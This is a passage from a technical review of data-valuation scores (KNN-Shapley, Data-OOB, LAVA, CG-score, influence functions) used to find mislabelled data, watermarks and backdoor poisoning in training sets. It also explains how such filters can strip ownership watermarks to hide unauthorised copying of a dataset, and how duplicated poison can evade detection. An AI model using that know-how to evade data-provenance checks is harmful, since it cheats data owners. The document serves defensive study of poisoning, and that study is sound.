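Wu and colleagues ran this test on three datasets. In the main one, they flipped 10% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and scored the points for a three-layer neural network. KNN-Shapley found errors faster than all the other methods, including two sampling methods that estimate Shapley values for the network itself. The leave-one-out scores did worse than the Shapley scores. The methods ranked in the same order on text messages with 20% of the labels flipped and on flower photographs with 10% flipped. Wu and colleagues plot these results as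 curves but don't state detection rates.

They also repeated the Fashion-MNIST test with five different image embeddings. The choice of embedding made little difference to KNN-Shapley, while leave-one-out scores for the same nearest-neighbour classifier were about as good as random with all five. The similar results across embeddings need not contradict Dey and Islam's finding that features can decide whether a label check works, because all five embeddings came from networks that were trained on ImageNet and had not learned the false labels.

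Other experiments use a validation-free score that Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, designed for bagging models, which combine many simple models trained on different random samples of the data. Their version uses a random forest of 800 decision trees. Each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the points. The score of a point $(x_i, y_i)$ is the share of correct predictions among the trees that did not train on it:

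$$\psi_i = \frac{\text{trees that left out point } i \text{ and predict } y_i}{\text{trees that left out point } i}$$

About 290 trees predict a label for each point. If most of them predict "cat" for a point labelled "dog", the rest of the data does not support that label. Unlike a Shapley value, the score does not directly measure a point's contribution to performance, but Kwon and Zou prove that it ranks two points in the same order as a particular influence function if their influences differ by enough.

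They flipped 10% of the labels in twelve datasets, most of them tables of numbers, and compared the methods by F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. With 10,000 training points, Data-OOB had a higher F1 than KNN-Shapley on eleven of the twelve datasets. The averages were 0.58 and 0.38, but the results varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | KNN-Shapley | Data-OOB |
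|---|---|---|
| lawschool | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| pol | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| jannis | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| covertype | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The jannis result shows that a filter that looks for surprising labels cannot work well when correct labels are often surprising too. A logistic regression trained on that dataset classified only about 72.5% of the test points correctly. If the forest does about as well, its predictions disagree with roughly a quarter of the correct labels, and these clean points outnumber the flipped ones by more than two to one.

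Kwon and Zou warn that Data-OOB can also give high scores to harmful points if they are duplicated, a weakness that matters for deliberate poisoning. A tree that left out one copy has probably trained on another, and so has learned its label. The chance of this is about 63% with two copies and about 98% with five. Kwon and Zou suggest removing duplicates first, but this would not catch near-copies.

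*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods in a common software framework. The main analysis used six tabular datasets, with 1,000 training points from each and between 5% and 20% of the labels flipped. Data-OOB found the flipped labels best on most datasets and at most noise levels. KNN-Shapley, two sampling-based Shapley methods and DVRL, which learns a weight for each training point by reinforcement learning, formed a middle group. Leave-one-out scores, influence functions, LAVA and three other methods did about as well as random scores. On MiniBooNE with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65, KNN-Shapley 0.53 and random scores 0.29.

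LAVA performed poorly there but did better in the paper that introduced it. *LAVA* describes a test on CIFAR-10 in which a quarter of the 50,000 images received random labels. With 10,000 validation images, LAVA found the errors faster than KNN-Shapley, influence functions and two versions of TracIn. A model trained on the remaining data kept its accuracy even after 20,000 images were removed.

In a second result, LAVA uses only 2,000 validation images and has a detection rate of 80% at a removal budget of 25,000 images. This rate must be recall, because a precision of 80% would mean 20,000 errors and the dataset contains only 12,500. LAVA therefore found 10,000 of the 12,500 errors, and the other 15,000 images it selected were clean. Its precision was 40%, compared with 25% for a random selection. Deleting all 25,000 selected images would discard half the dataset and leave 2,500 errors in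 the other half, reducing the error rate from 25% to 10%. According to the paper, the best competing method needed 10,000 validation images to do as well.

Several differences could explain why the benchmark found so little. The CIFAR-10 experiments used image features learned from the validation set, and even the smaller experiment had a training set twice the size of the benchmark's. Jiang and colleagues also point to the default transport cost, which they say is sensitive to noise in the features. When they added noise only to the features, LAVA generally beat every other method by a wide margin. Its success with label errors seems to depend on features and settings that suit the task.

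### Where to cut the ranking

These experiments show how well a score ranks the points. A defender must also decide how many points to remove, without knowing how many labels are wrong.

Kwon and Zou, and later Jiang and colleagues, split the scores into two groups with k-means, which places each value in the cluster with the nearest average. They flag every point in the lower cluster. This needs no estimate of the error rate, but it always produces two clusters, even for a dataset with no errors. K-means splits random scores roughly in half, so random scores catch about half of the errors. With 20% of the labels flipped, this gives a recall of 0.5, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.29, which matches the random result on MiniBooNE. With 10% flipped, the random F1 is about 0.17. Some of the difference between methods may come from the split, because a good ranking with no clear gap in its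 scores can still produce a poor F1.

With KNN-Shapley, a threshold of zero misses many harmful points because their values are positive, although zero seems a more natural threshold since a negative Shapley value means that a point lowers performance on average. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, using 10,000 sentences from SST-2, a dataset for classifying text as positive or negative. They sorted the sentences by value into 20 equal groups and measured the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier with each group removed in turn. Only 1,452 sentences had negative values, but another 4,548 with positive values were in groups whose removal improved accuracy.

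This happens because the Shapley value includes small subsets. In subsets with fewer than $K$ members, a point with a matching label gains credit and a point with any other label loses nothing. Every matching point, however distant, therefore receives the same $1/N$ from which the recursion starts. In a task with two equally common classes, either label matches half of the validation points, so every training point receives an average bonus of $1/(2N)$, even if its label is wrong.

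For the SST-2 data this bonus is 0.00005. Yang and colleagues estimate that the true boundary between harmful and helpful points lies at about 0.00014, so the bonus explains roughly a third of the gap from zero. Wang and Jia's version of KNN-Shapley, which divides by the actual number of voters, lowers the boundary to 0.00008. The rest of the gap probably comes from subsets that have more than $K$ members but are still sparse enough for distant points to vote.

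Calibrated KNN-Shapley leaves out all subsets below a minimum size $T$. Yang and colleagues recommend $T = N - 2K$, which gives a value of zero to every point except the $2K$ nearest to each validation point, or the 20 nearest with their setting of $K=10$. This moved the SST-2 boundary to 0.000016. Across nine datasets, the share of harmful points on the wrong side of zero was 56% for the original method, 42% for Wang and Jia's version and 10% for the calibrated one.

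The calibration also improved the ranking. When Yang and colleagues removed the lowest-valued 30% of points under each method, average accuracy was 89.8% with the calibrated values and 86.4% with the original ones, compared with 82.9% for the full data. They then flipped labels in three image datasets and removed the points with negative values. The calibrated version gave the highest accuracy on all three, and its accuracy changed little as the share of flipped labels rose.

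The paper's main text does not describe a separate test set, so the reported accuracy may come from the same validation points that produced the values. If so, part of these gains is a better fit to those points. The SST-2 result also shows that a point can be harmful without being mislabelled. Yang and colleagues had not changed any labels in that experiment, yet removing all 6,000 harmful sentences (60% of the data) raised accuracy from 72.7% to 89.8%. It is very unlikely that so many labels were wrong. Many of the sentences probably had correct labels but lay among sentences of the other class in the embedding, where they misled a nearest-neighbour vote.

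### Rare examples look like errors

The main sign of a label error is that the rest of the data gives the label little support, but this is also true of correctly labelled examples that are unusual. An ostrich labelled "bird" may look less like the other birds than an aeroplane mislabelled as a bird does. Any score based on how hard a point is to learn, or how badly it fits its class, will tend to flag both kinds of example.

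Three scores from research on training difficulty show the problem. The forgetting score counts how often a network classifies a training point correctly at one step and then gets it wrong at the next. EL2N measures the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the given label, usually early in training and averaged over several runs. The complexity-gap score, or CG-score, comes from Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*. It uses a theoretical measure of how hard a dataset is for a very wide two-layer network to learn:

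$$\text{CG}(i) = y^{\top} H^{-1} y - y_{-i}^{\top} H_{-i}^{-1} y_{-i}$$

Here $y$ is the list of labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and $H$ is a table of similarities between the inputs. The subscript $-i$ means that point $i$ has been removed. The CG-score therefore measures how much the difficulty drops when the point is removed, and it requires neither training nor a validation set. For all three scores, a high value means the point is suspicious.

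On clean data, high-scoring points are often useful. Ki and colleagues removed 40% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 dataset, starting with low-scoring images, and lost less than one point of accuracy. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed high-scoring images first. A defender who filters out high-scoring points from a dataset with few errors will therefore start by deleting some of its most informative examples.

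When errors are planted in a dataset, they tend to get the highest scores, followed by unusual clean points. Ki and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranked the images from lowest to highest CG-score, and trained networks on different windows of the ranking, each containing half the images. The best window ran from the 30th to the 80th percentile. Accuracy dropped quickly when the window moved higher and took in the mislabelled images. It also fell when the window moved lower, because typical images replaced unusual ones.

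To separate the two groups without knowing the error rate, Ki and colleagues use the one term of the CG-score in which a point's own label interacts with the other labels. Its sign roughly indicates whether an image is more similar to images of other classes than to those of its own class. They flag the image if the sign is positive. The results below come from their counts:

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
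|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Mislabelled images flagged | 11,796 | 7,146 |
| Clean images flagged | 3,462 | 8,331 |
| Recall | 98% | 71% |
| Precision | 77% | 46% |

The rule works well on simple pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, however, it flags more clean images than mislabelled ones and still misses over a quarter of the errors. Knowing the error rate would help somewhat. When Ki and colleagues selected the top 20% of CIFAR-10 images by the same term, precision and recall were both 56%.

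Self-influence has the same difficulty with rare examples. It is closely related to EL2N, since TracIn's self-influence sums the squared gradient length over training and EL2N approximates the gradient length at one moment. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the CG-score found planted errors faster than EL2N and the forgetting score, and its ranking was close to perfect. The three methods performed more similarly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. *LAVA* tested self-influence directly, and the LAVA method beat it on CIFAR-10. All these comparisons use randomly flipped labels, which should suit self-influence because few neighbouring points share the same false label.

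Selecting data by Shapley value can also discard useful points, though for a different reason. Kwon and Zou kept the 20% of MiniBooNE points with the highest KNN-Shapley values and found that one of the two classes had disappeared. They attribute this to KNN-Shapley giving higher values to points surrounded by others of the same class. Keeping a fixed share of each class would prevent the loss of a whole class, but it could still remove rare examples within one.

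### Finding errors and improving the model

Some label errors reduce a model's accuracy much more than others. A dog labelled "cat" among a hundred correctly labelled dogs is easy to detect, but correcting it doesn't improve accuracy, because the nearest-neighbour vote around it is already right.

Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, tested this difference directly. They developed fast algorithms for the Banzhaf value, which averages a point's marginal contribution over all subsets with equal weight on every subset:

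$$\beta(z) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \bigl( U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \bigr)$$

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, while the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset. Since most subsets contain about half of the data, very small ones have almost no effect on the Banzhaf value.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the utility. Standard KNN-Shapley uses a soft-label utility, which is the share of correct votes. Their Banzhaf method uses a hard-label utility, which is 1 if the majority vote is correct and 0 otherwise. If all five neighbours vote correctly, changing one vote to a wrong one lowers the soft-label utility from 1 to 0.8 but leaves the hard-label utility at 1, because the majority is still correct.

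In the first experiment, they flipped labels in twelve datasets and checked which methods ranked the flipped points lowest. Averaged over the datasets, soft-label KNN-Shapley found 50% of the errors, influence functions 45% and hard-label Banzhaf values 26%, while random scores found 8%. In the second experiment, they reversed the labels of the lowest-valued points and measured the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. With soft-label KNN-Shapley, the first reversals often made no difference to accuracy, even though many of them corrected planted errors. Reversing the labels of the points with the lowest hard-label values raised accuracy significantly, although these points were often not planted errors.

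The score that found the most errors did not lead to the largest improvement. Soft-label values are the better choice for a team that wants accurate labels, but hard-label values may work better if the team can check only a few points and cares only about the model.

The details of the experiments weaken this conclusion somewhat. The recall figures are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that each average was computed from about 22 flipped points. A difference on one dataset may therefore come from a few points, although soft-label KNN-Shapley beat the hard-label Banzhaf values on eleven of the twelve datasets. The paper says that 5% of the data was flipped and 5% was flagged, but recall is consistently twice precision. This is possible only if the method flagged twice as many points as were flipped, in which case a perfect ranking would have a precision of 50%.

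A more serious limitation of the accuracy test is that it may have used the same points to compute the values and to measure accuracy. The paper describes one test set for each dataset, and the values are defined on test points. If so, hard-label values had a built-in advantage, because they measure a training point's effect on accuracy on those same test points. The second experiment also reversed labels, whereas most filters delete points. Reversing a correct label creates a new error, and any gain from doing so may disappear with a different classifier or new test data.

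Kwon and Zou's removal experiment is a better guide to practical benefit. They computed values with a random forest, removed the lowest-valued points, trained a logistic regression on the rest, and tested it on 3,000 separate points. On the pol dataset with 10% of the labels flipped, removing the 80% of points with the lowest Data-OOB values raised accuracy from 87.9% to 90.9%. On jannis, the same removal lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Data-OOB was one of the best error detectors in the earlier comparisons, so a method that detects errors well can also improve the model.

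Results for influence functions vary between experiments. The method performed close to random in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark but second best in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which used an implementation from the same software framework. The two studies differ in their samples and settings, and neither result alone is a sound basis for choosing or rejecting the method.

### From planted errors to real ones

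All the detection rates above are for labels that experimenters changed at random. Real annotators make different mistakes: they confuse similar classes, misread ambiguous examples and repeatedly misapply unclear instructions in the same way.

Mislabelled images are harder to find when the two classes involved look similar. In one experiment, *LAVA* removed a CIFAR-10 class from the list of possible labels and divided its 5,000 images among the other nine classes, so each received about 556 mislabelled images. When the removed class was deer, 94% of the first 500 images that LAVA selected from the "truck" class were mislabelled. When it was cats, the figure for the "dog" class was only 46%, though this was still well above the 10% expected by chance. Random label flips are usually more like the deer among the trucks, since most pairs of classes are easy to tell apart.

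Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack is an intermediate case, because it gives images the label of a similar class. A simple check of neighbouring labels, using features from an outside network, still separated the mislabelled images well from clean ones. However, the attacker chose those images to plant a backdoor, whereas an annotator's mistakes are more likely to involve dogs that look like cats.

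Real errors are also often rarer than planted ones, which lowers precision. Ki and colleagues' rule flagged 98% of the errors and 7% of the clean images in Fashion-MNIST, where 20% of the labels were wrong. If those rates stayed the same in a dataset with 2% errors, precision would fall from 77% to about 22%. The same change would lower precision on CIFAR-10 from 46% to about 7%. The rates would probably change a little, since clean images fit their classes better when fewer labels are wrong, but most flagged images would still be clean.

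Direct evidence on natural labelling errors is much more limited. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Beta Shapley, a variant that changes the weights on different subset sizes, identified mislabelled images in the CIFAR-100 test set. Ki and colleagues show the highest-scoring images from the unaltered MNIST and Fashion-MNIST datasets and mark several as possibly mislabelled. These examples show that the scores can rank real errors near the top. They do not give a detection rate, because measuring recall requires people to check the labels of a large random sample for errors that the score missed. Measuring recall for Confident Learning, the standard label-error method in Dey and Islam's tests, requires the same check.

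Labelling errors already in a dataset also affect experiments that plant new ones. If the experimenter assumes that the original labels are correct, each existing error the filter catches is counted as a false alarm, and the reported precision is slightly too low. This cannot explain the thousands of clean images flagged in CIFAR-10 unless its original labels are far worse than researchers generally suppose.

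Experiments with planted errors also normally keep the validation labels clean, while a real defender often has to take validation data from the same source as the training data. If annotators labelled every wolf "dog", a wolf in the training set would have wolves labelled "dog" as its nearest validation points, and KNN-Shapley would give it a positive value for agreeing with them. Data-OOB and self-influence don't use a validation set, but they would miss the error too, because the other training wolves have the same false label.

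## Watermark experiments, and averaging versus taking the maximum over validation points

Researchers have tested data-valuation scores on watermarks much less often than on label errors. The main evidence comes from a single study, which Wu and colleagues report in part. An earlier version of their paper, *An Empirical and Comparative Analysis of Data Valuation with Scalable Algorithms* (Jia, Sun and colleagues, 2019), gives the remaining details. The researchers planted watermarks in six training sets and ranked the images by each method's scores.

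| Watermark | Dataset | Training images | Share marked | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered corner pixels | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1,000 | 10% | Convolutional network |
| Altered corner pixels | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 10% | Convolutional network |
| The word "TEST" | PubFig-83 (faces) | 1,000 | 10% | ResNet-18 |
| Abstract images | MNIST | 10,000 | 10% | Logistic regression |
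| Abstract images | CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 3% | Convolutional network |
| Abstract images | SVHN (house numbers) | 3,000 | 3% | ResNet-18 |

The top three rows show pattern-based watermarks and the bottom three show instance-based ones. As in the label-error tests, the results are presented as curves, without stated detection rates.

### Pattern-based watermarks

KNN-Shapley found the pattern-based watermarks fastest on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, one of the sampling-based Shapley methods did about as well but took much longer to run. On MNIST and PubFig-83, the methods that retrain the real model produced no scores within three hours, so Jia, Sun and colleagues left them out. They compared KNN-Shapley there only with random scores and leave-one-out scores for the same nearest-neighbour classifier, so the results on those two datasets give little evidence of how it compares with stronger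 methods.

KNN-Shapley probably succeeds mainly because the watermarked images are mislabelled, not because of the pattern itself. The Fashion-MNIST task was to tell T-shirts from shirts. If the owner alters a few corner pixels of a T-shirt and labels it "shirt", a network that has never learned the pattern still embeds the image near other T-shirts. Its nearest validation images are therefore labelled "T-shirt", and it gets a negative score just as an ordinary label error would. Wu and colleagues repeated this test with the five embeddings from their label-error test, and the choice of embedding again made little difference.

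These three experiments are therefore good evidence that KNN-Shapley can find watermarks with wrong labels, but they don't show whether it can find a pattern added only to images that already belong to the target class.

### Why the average failed on abstract images

An abstract image has no natural class, so its label doesn't contradict anything. Wu and colleagues still expected such images to have low values, but they found that the average KNN-Shapley value did not separate watermarks from clean images well. Both kinds of image had low scores on some validation points.

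The KNN-Shapley formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the training set has 9,000 digits, split equally among the ten classes, and 1,000 abstract images, with labels assigned evenly across those classes. The validation set has 100 digits from each class, and $K=5$. Suppose for now that the classes form perfectly separate clusters and that the abstract images are farther from every validation digit than any training digit is.

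A clean "4" then scores about 1/900, or 0.0011, on each validation "4" and almost zero on everything else, so its average is about 0.00011. An abstract image labelled "4" scores about 0.0001 on each validation "4", because the formula gives even the most distant point some credit for a matching label. Its average is about 0.00001. The clean digit's average is about eleven times higher, so averaging would work in this ideal case.

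Now suppose one clean "4" looks like a "9" and is among the five nearest neighbours of a single validation "9". If the other four are labelled "9", the clean "4" scores about −0.199 on that image. Its scores on all 100 validation "4"s total only 0.11, so its average falls to about −0.00009 and it ranks below the abstract images. Its highest score on any validation image is still 0.0011, compared with about 0.0001 for an abstract image.

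Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the average with the maximum. If $s_{ij}$ is the KNN-Shapley value of training point $i$ on validation point $j$, their score, max-KNN-Shapley, is

$$v_{\max}(i) = \max_j s_{ij}$$

The filter flags the points with the lowest maximum score over the validation images. A clean image usually helps the model with at least one validation image, even if it does harm elsewhere. An abstract image resembles none of the validation images, so it helps very little with any of them.

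On all three datasets, max-KNN-Shapley found the abstract images faster than every other method tested. On MNIST, the other methods included ordinary KNN-Shapley, leave-one-out scores and two sampling methods for the real model's Shapley values. The comparison of embeddings also reports good results for abstract images on MNIST, but its legend lists ordinary KNN-Shapley, which was supposed to have failed. The legend may use a shortened name for max-KNN-Shapley.

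### Finding watermarks and removing them

Six experiments with two families of watermark are too few to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a model trainer can always remove watermarks by using data values. They also measured only how fast the scores find watermarks, and do not report retraining the model without the flagged images and repeating the owner's test.

A filter may need to find nearly all the marks to defeat that test. Suppose an owner plants 90 abstract images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the filter removes 72 of them. The retrained model has still learned the other 18. If it also gets one in ten of the removed images right by chance, it will get about 25 of the 90 right. A model trained on none of the images would get about nine right. The difference is large enough for the owner to make a convincing case, even though the filter's recall was 80%.

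The watermarks worked before filtering. The models gave the assigned label to 98% of the abstract images in the MNIST experiment and to all of them in the other two. Accuracy on normal images was between 98.1% and 100%. These figures are so high for models trained on a few thousand images that they were probably measured on the training images. That is the right measure for the abstract images, since the owner tests the model on those same images.

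### An example where each rule misses something

Taking the maximum is not generally better than averaging. The invented scores below, for four validation points, show how the two rules differ.

| Training point | Scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30, −0.12, −0.10, −0.08 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Watermark | 0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mislabelled | 0.20, −0.25, −0.25, −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

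The mean gives the clean point and the watermark the same score. The maximum separates them clearly because the clean point helps a lot with one validation point. But the maximum fails to flag the mislabelled point, which might be a dog labelled "cat" that looks like one of the validation cats. The maximum keeps only its high score on that cat and ignores the harm it does to predictions on the validation dogs.

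A defender who expects both problems could flag a point if either its mean or its maximum is low. With cut-offs of −0.05 for the mean and 0.05 for the maximum, this rule flags both bad points in the table but not the clean one. On real data, each additional rule adds false alarms, and the defender has to divide the removal budget between the two rankings.

### Other ways to combine the scores

The mean and the sum produce the same ranking because they differ only by a constant factor, the number of validation points. Top-$k$ aggregation averages a training point's $k$ highest scores. It equals the maximum when $k=1$ and the mean when $k$ is the size of the validation set.

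Per-class aggregation averages a training point's scores separately over the validation points of each class. This helps when a class is rare. If a training point scores −0.1 on all ten validation points of a rare class and zero on the 990 others, its overall mean is only −0.001, but its mean for the rare class is −0.1. Each training point then has several scores, so the defender needs a rule for using them, such as flagging any point with a very low score for one class.

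The watermark filter flags training points whose maximum value over the validation points is low. To find the cause of a single output, the defender instead looks for training points with a high maximum influence, a signal that averaging can hide almost completely.

Suppose a poisoned point has an influence of 5 on one of 1,000 validation points and none on the others, so its mean influence is 0.005. Suppose also that there are 50,000 clean training points, whose influences on each validation point are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their means will typically differ from zero by about 0.03, six times the poisoned point's mean, so ranking by the mean will not separate it from the clean points. If the points are ranked by their maximum influence instead, the poisoned point will be close to the top of the list, because only about 14 of the clean points will reach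 5 on any validation point by chance.

That advantage shrinks as the validation set grows. With 10,000 validation points, about 140 clean points would reach 5 by chance, and with 100,000 about 1,400 would. Real influence scores would add more false alarms, because gradient lengths vary so much that the scores often have more extreme values than this kind of noise. Top-$k$ is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. With $k=10$, an isolated influence of 5 adds 0.5 to the score, a hundred times more than it adds to the mean of 1,000 points, and one accidental extreme value affects the score less than it would affect the maximum.

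No aggregation rule can recover a signal that is missing from every validation point. If a poisoned point and a clean point have the same score on every validation point, any rule will rank them equally. Taking the maximum over clean photographs therefore cannot reveal how a training point affects images that carry a trigger.

### What the maximum gives up

Adding validation points can raise a training point's maximum but can never lower it, so a cut-off chosen for a validation set of 1,000 points will flag too few points with a validation set of 10,000. A small validation set can cause too many points to be flagged. If the training set contains an unusual but genuine style of handwritten "7" and the validation set contains no similar digit, that "7" may not help with any validation point and may look like a watermark. Taking the maximum protects clean points that are sometimes harmful better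 than taking the mean does, but it can still flag rare clean points.

One bad validation point can also make a bad training point look clean. In the digit example, suppose an abstract image labelled "4" ends up in the validation set by mistake, and its nearest training image is a watermark with the same label. If a tenth of the other training labels are also "4", the watermark's score on that image raises its maximum from 0.0001 to about 0.18, far above that of a typical clean digit.

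Averaging does not give enough protection against the bad image, even though each validation image has only one thousandth of the weight, because average KNN-Shapley values are so small. In the example, the bad image adds 0.00018 to the watermark's average, which is more than the average of a typical clean digit. Checking the validation set by hand therefore matters under either rule.

Taking the maximum also loses the additivity of the Shapley value. Average KNN-Shapley values add up to the classifier's utility, which is at most 1. In the ideal version of the digit example, the maxima of the 9,000 clean images add up to about 10, which does not correspond to any utility. A data market therefore could not use these scores to divide payments. Zero also fails as a cut-off. Under the original formula, every training point whose label occurs in the validation set has a maximum of at least $1/N$,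 so deleting every point with a score below zero would remove none of them.

### Comparisons of aggregation rules for language models

Few studies compare aggregation rules directly, and the recent ones concern language models rather than watermarks. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) come closest to a screening test in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They used four language models, from RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) to Mistral 7B (about seven billion), and eight standard text datasets. For each dataset, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels. They scored the examples by their influence on 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, and retrained the model. They repeated each test ten times.

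Averaging has two weaknesses, according to Vitel and Chhabra. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, and a few very large scores can dominate the rest. They tested two alternatives that use only the order of the training points. Rank aggregation lets each validation point rank all the training points and adds up the ranks. Vote aggregation counts only the low end of each ranking:

$$\text{Vote}(i) = -\sum_j \max\bigl(k - r_{ij},\, 0\bigr)$$

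where $r_{ij}$ is the number of training points with a lower influence on validation point $j$ than point $i$ has. The training point with the lowest influence receives $k$ votes, the next receives $k-1$, and so on down to zero. The points with the most votes are the most suspicious. The method also collects separate votes from different layers of the network.

On Mistral 7B, voting led to better retrained models than averaging on most datasets when the scores came from TracIn or from DataInf, an approximation to the influence function. The improvement was especially large for TracIn scores from the final classification layer, which rose from twelfth place to joint first in the overall ranking of methods. Voting made the results worse for cosine scores, which compare the direction of gradients and ignore their length. This is probably because cosine scores already remove the differences in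 gradient length that let a few validation points dominate, so converting them to ranks mainly discards information.

The choice of rule could determine whether screening was worthwhile. On Llama-3.2 1B with ordinary averaging, no combination of influence method and layer beat removing the same number of examples at random. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so many of them looked helpful. Voting improved the TracIn results on this model, while rank aggregation did slightly better than voting for DataInf.

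The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how scores are combined across validation points, because Vitel and Chhabra also changed how they combined layers. Their rank and vote methods also ignore validation examples that the model misclassifies, whereas the average includes them. Some of the improvement may come from dropping those examples, which tend to have large gradients. A fairer comparison would average over the same correctly classified examples.

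Voting can also dilute a signal that appears on very few validation points. With 4,500 training points, 500 validation points and $k=1{,}350$ (the number of examples removed), an average training point collects about 101,000 votes per layer, while being the most harmful point for one validation point adds only 1,350. With $k=10$, an average point collects about six votes, so the ten votes for being the most harmful on one validation point make a visible difference. In a test on another model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn and DataInf found the most flipped labels with $k$ between 10 and 50, well below the number of examples to be removed.

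Other comparisons come from research on choosing useful training data, which uses the opposite end of the ranking. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million to train one language model for seven tasks. For each task, they scored a candidate by its greatest similarity to any of the task's sample questions. They then compared averaging each candidate's scores over the seven tasks with round-robin selection, which takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each task in turn.

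Round-robin gave an average test score of 50.9, against 47.9 for averaging. With a different similarity measure, the scores were 48.0 and 44.9. Ivison and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. Similarities were consistently higher for GSM8k (school mathematics problems) than for AlpacaEval (general chat), so averaging favoured candidates that helped with mathematics. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap was about 3 points with both similarity measures.

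*ICONS* (2025), a data-selection method for models that handle both images and text, faces the same problem. The average influence was 0.00168 on one benchmark and −0.00028 on another, so raw scores are not comparable between tasks. Taking the maximum does not help, because it will usually come from the task with the largest scores. *ICONS* instead uses voting across tasks.

*DeGMatch* (2026) measured how well different selection rules cover individual reference questions. It selected 30,000 candidates for training a model to reason and counted how many of each question's 1,000 nearest candidates were kept. For the worst-covered question, round-robin kept 893, the maximum kept 96 and the mean kept 40. But the maximum had a slightly higher overall similarity to the target questions than round-robin (0.522 against 0.519), so a selection can have high overall similarity while including very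 few of the nearest candidates for one question.

A defender could use round-robin to look for harmful points, flagging the training point that most harms each validation point in turn. In the earlier example, the first round would probably find the poison, which has an influence of 5 on one validation point. The same round could also flag up to 999 clean points, one for each of the other validation points, so this method needs a large removal budget.

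*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats data representation and the selection rule as separate components, which would be useful in watermark research too. So far, the evidence for using the maximum against instance-based watermarks comes from three experiments in one study, and the language-model comparisons include no watermarks.

### Newer watermarks

The abstract images and visible patterns in these experiments are early watermark designs. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes several later ways for owners to show that someone trained a model on their data. Some are clean-label, and some of these also make pixel changes too small to see. Such an image can still help with normal validation points of its class, so its mean and maximum scores over the validation points may not be low.

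Some newer watermarks cause no wrong predictions. They slightly change how confident a model is on marked inputs, and the owner uses a statistical test to compare marked with unmarked inputs. If a marked image teaches the model as much about its class as the original image did, its data value will be about the same. Dataset fingerprints leave the data unchanged. The owner checks whether the model is unusually confident on the images in the dataset, as models often are on examples they trained on. A filter has no marked subset to remove, because every training image is part of the evidence.

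Existing filters have had mixed results against these methods. Zhu and colleagues tested Meta-Sift, which selects a cleaner subset of the data before training but does not use data-valuation scores. In their main comparison, the owner could still verify two backdoor watermarks after filtering, one of them a BadNets-style mark with wrong labels, but the statistical evidence for a confidence-based watermark and a fingerprint fell below the usual threshold. The same paper reports an evasion method that does not depend on finding the marked images. It defeated all eleven ownership tests with a small loss of accuracy. The comparison did not include KNN-Shapley or its maximum version, so how they would perform remains an open question.

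### Watermark removal as an attack

A data-valuation score does not depend on why someone altered an image, so the same filter can remove an attacker's backdoor or a mark that a photographer added to prove ownership. Someone who copied a dataset without permission could use the filter to hide the copying, and a licensed developer could remove the mark by accident while cleaning up labels.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) point out in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* that legitimate owners use other poisoning techniques too. Some owners make small changes to their data that prevent a model from learning properly from it, so that the data is of little use to anyone who takes it without permission. An authorised user who doesn't know about the changes may mistake them for an attack or train a poor model.

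Zhu, Yu and Gao propose adding a separate watermark so that authorised users can detect the owner's changes. The owner gives these users a secret key, a list $\zeta$ with one number for each pixel value in an image $x$. The user multiplies each pixel value by the matching number and adds up the results to get $\zeta^{\top}x$. The owner designs the watermark to make this total larger for altered images than for clean ones, and they prove that checking the total identifies altered images with high probability if the watermark covers enough of the image. Authorised users therefore don't need a data-valuation filter to detect the changes, and in one version of the scheme they can also reverse them. Unauthorised users can still run such a filter.

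Watermarking could also cost a data owner money in a market that pays by data value, because the mislabelled and abstract images used as watermarks would probably earn less than the same number of ordinary images.

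## Backdoor and poisoning experiments with only clean validation data

A defender who suspects a backdoor rarely has an example of it and usually has only clean validation points, which cannot show the effect the attacker wants. Scores computed on these points can still reflect side effects of the poisoning, such as a label that contradicts the image or features that are unusual for the class.

### LAVA on CIFAR-10

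The most detailed attack results for a data-valuation score come from *LAVA*, which gives low values to training points that are hard to match with the validation set. Its main tests used 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 clean validation images. The first tested a dirty-label backdoor called Trojan Square, which added a small square to 2,500 training images (5%) and relabelled them "airplane". The 20% of images with the lowest values contained at least 80% of the poisoned images. Deleting that 20% would remove at least 2,000 poisoned images and up to 8,000 clean ones, leaving up to 500 poisoned images among the other 40,000.

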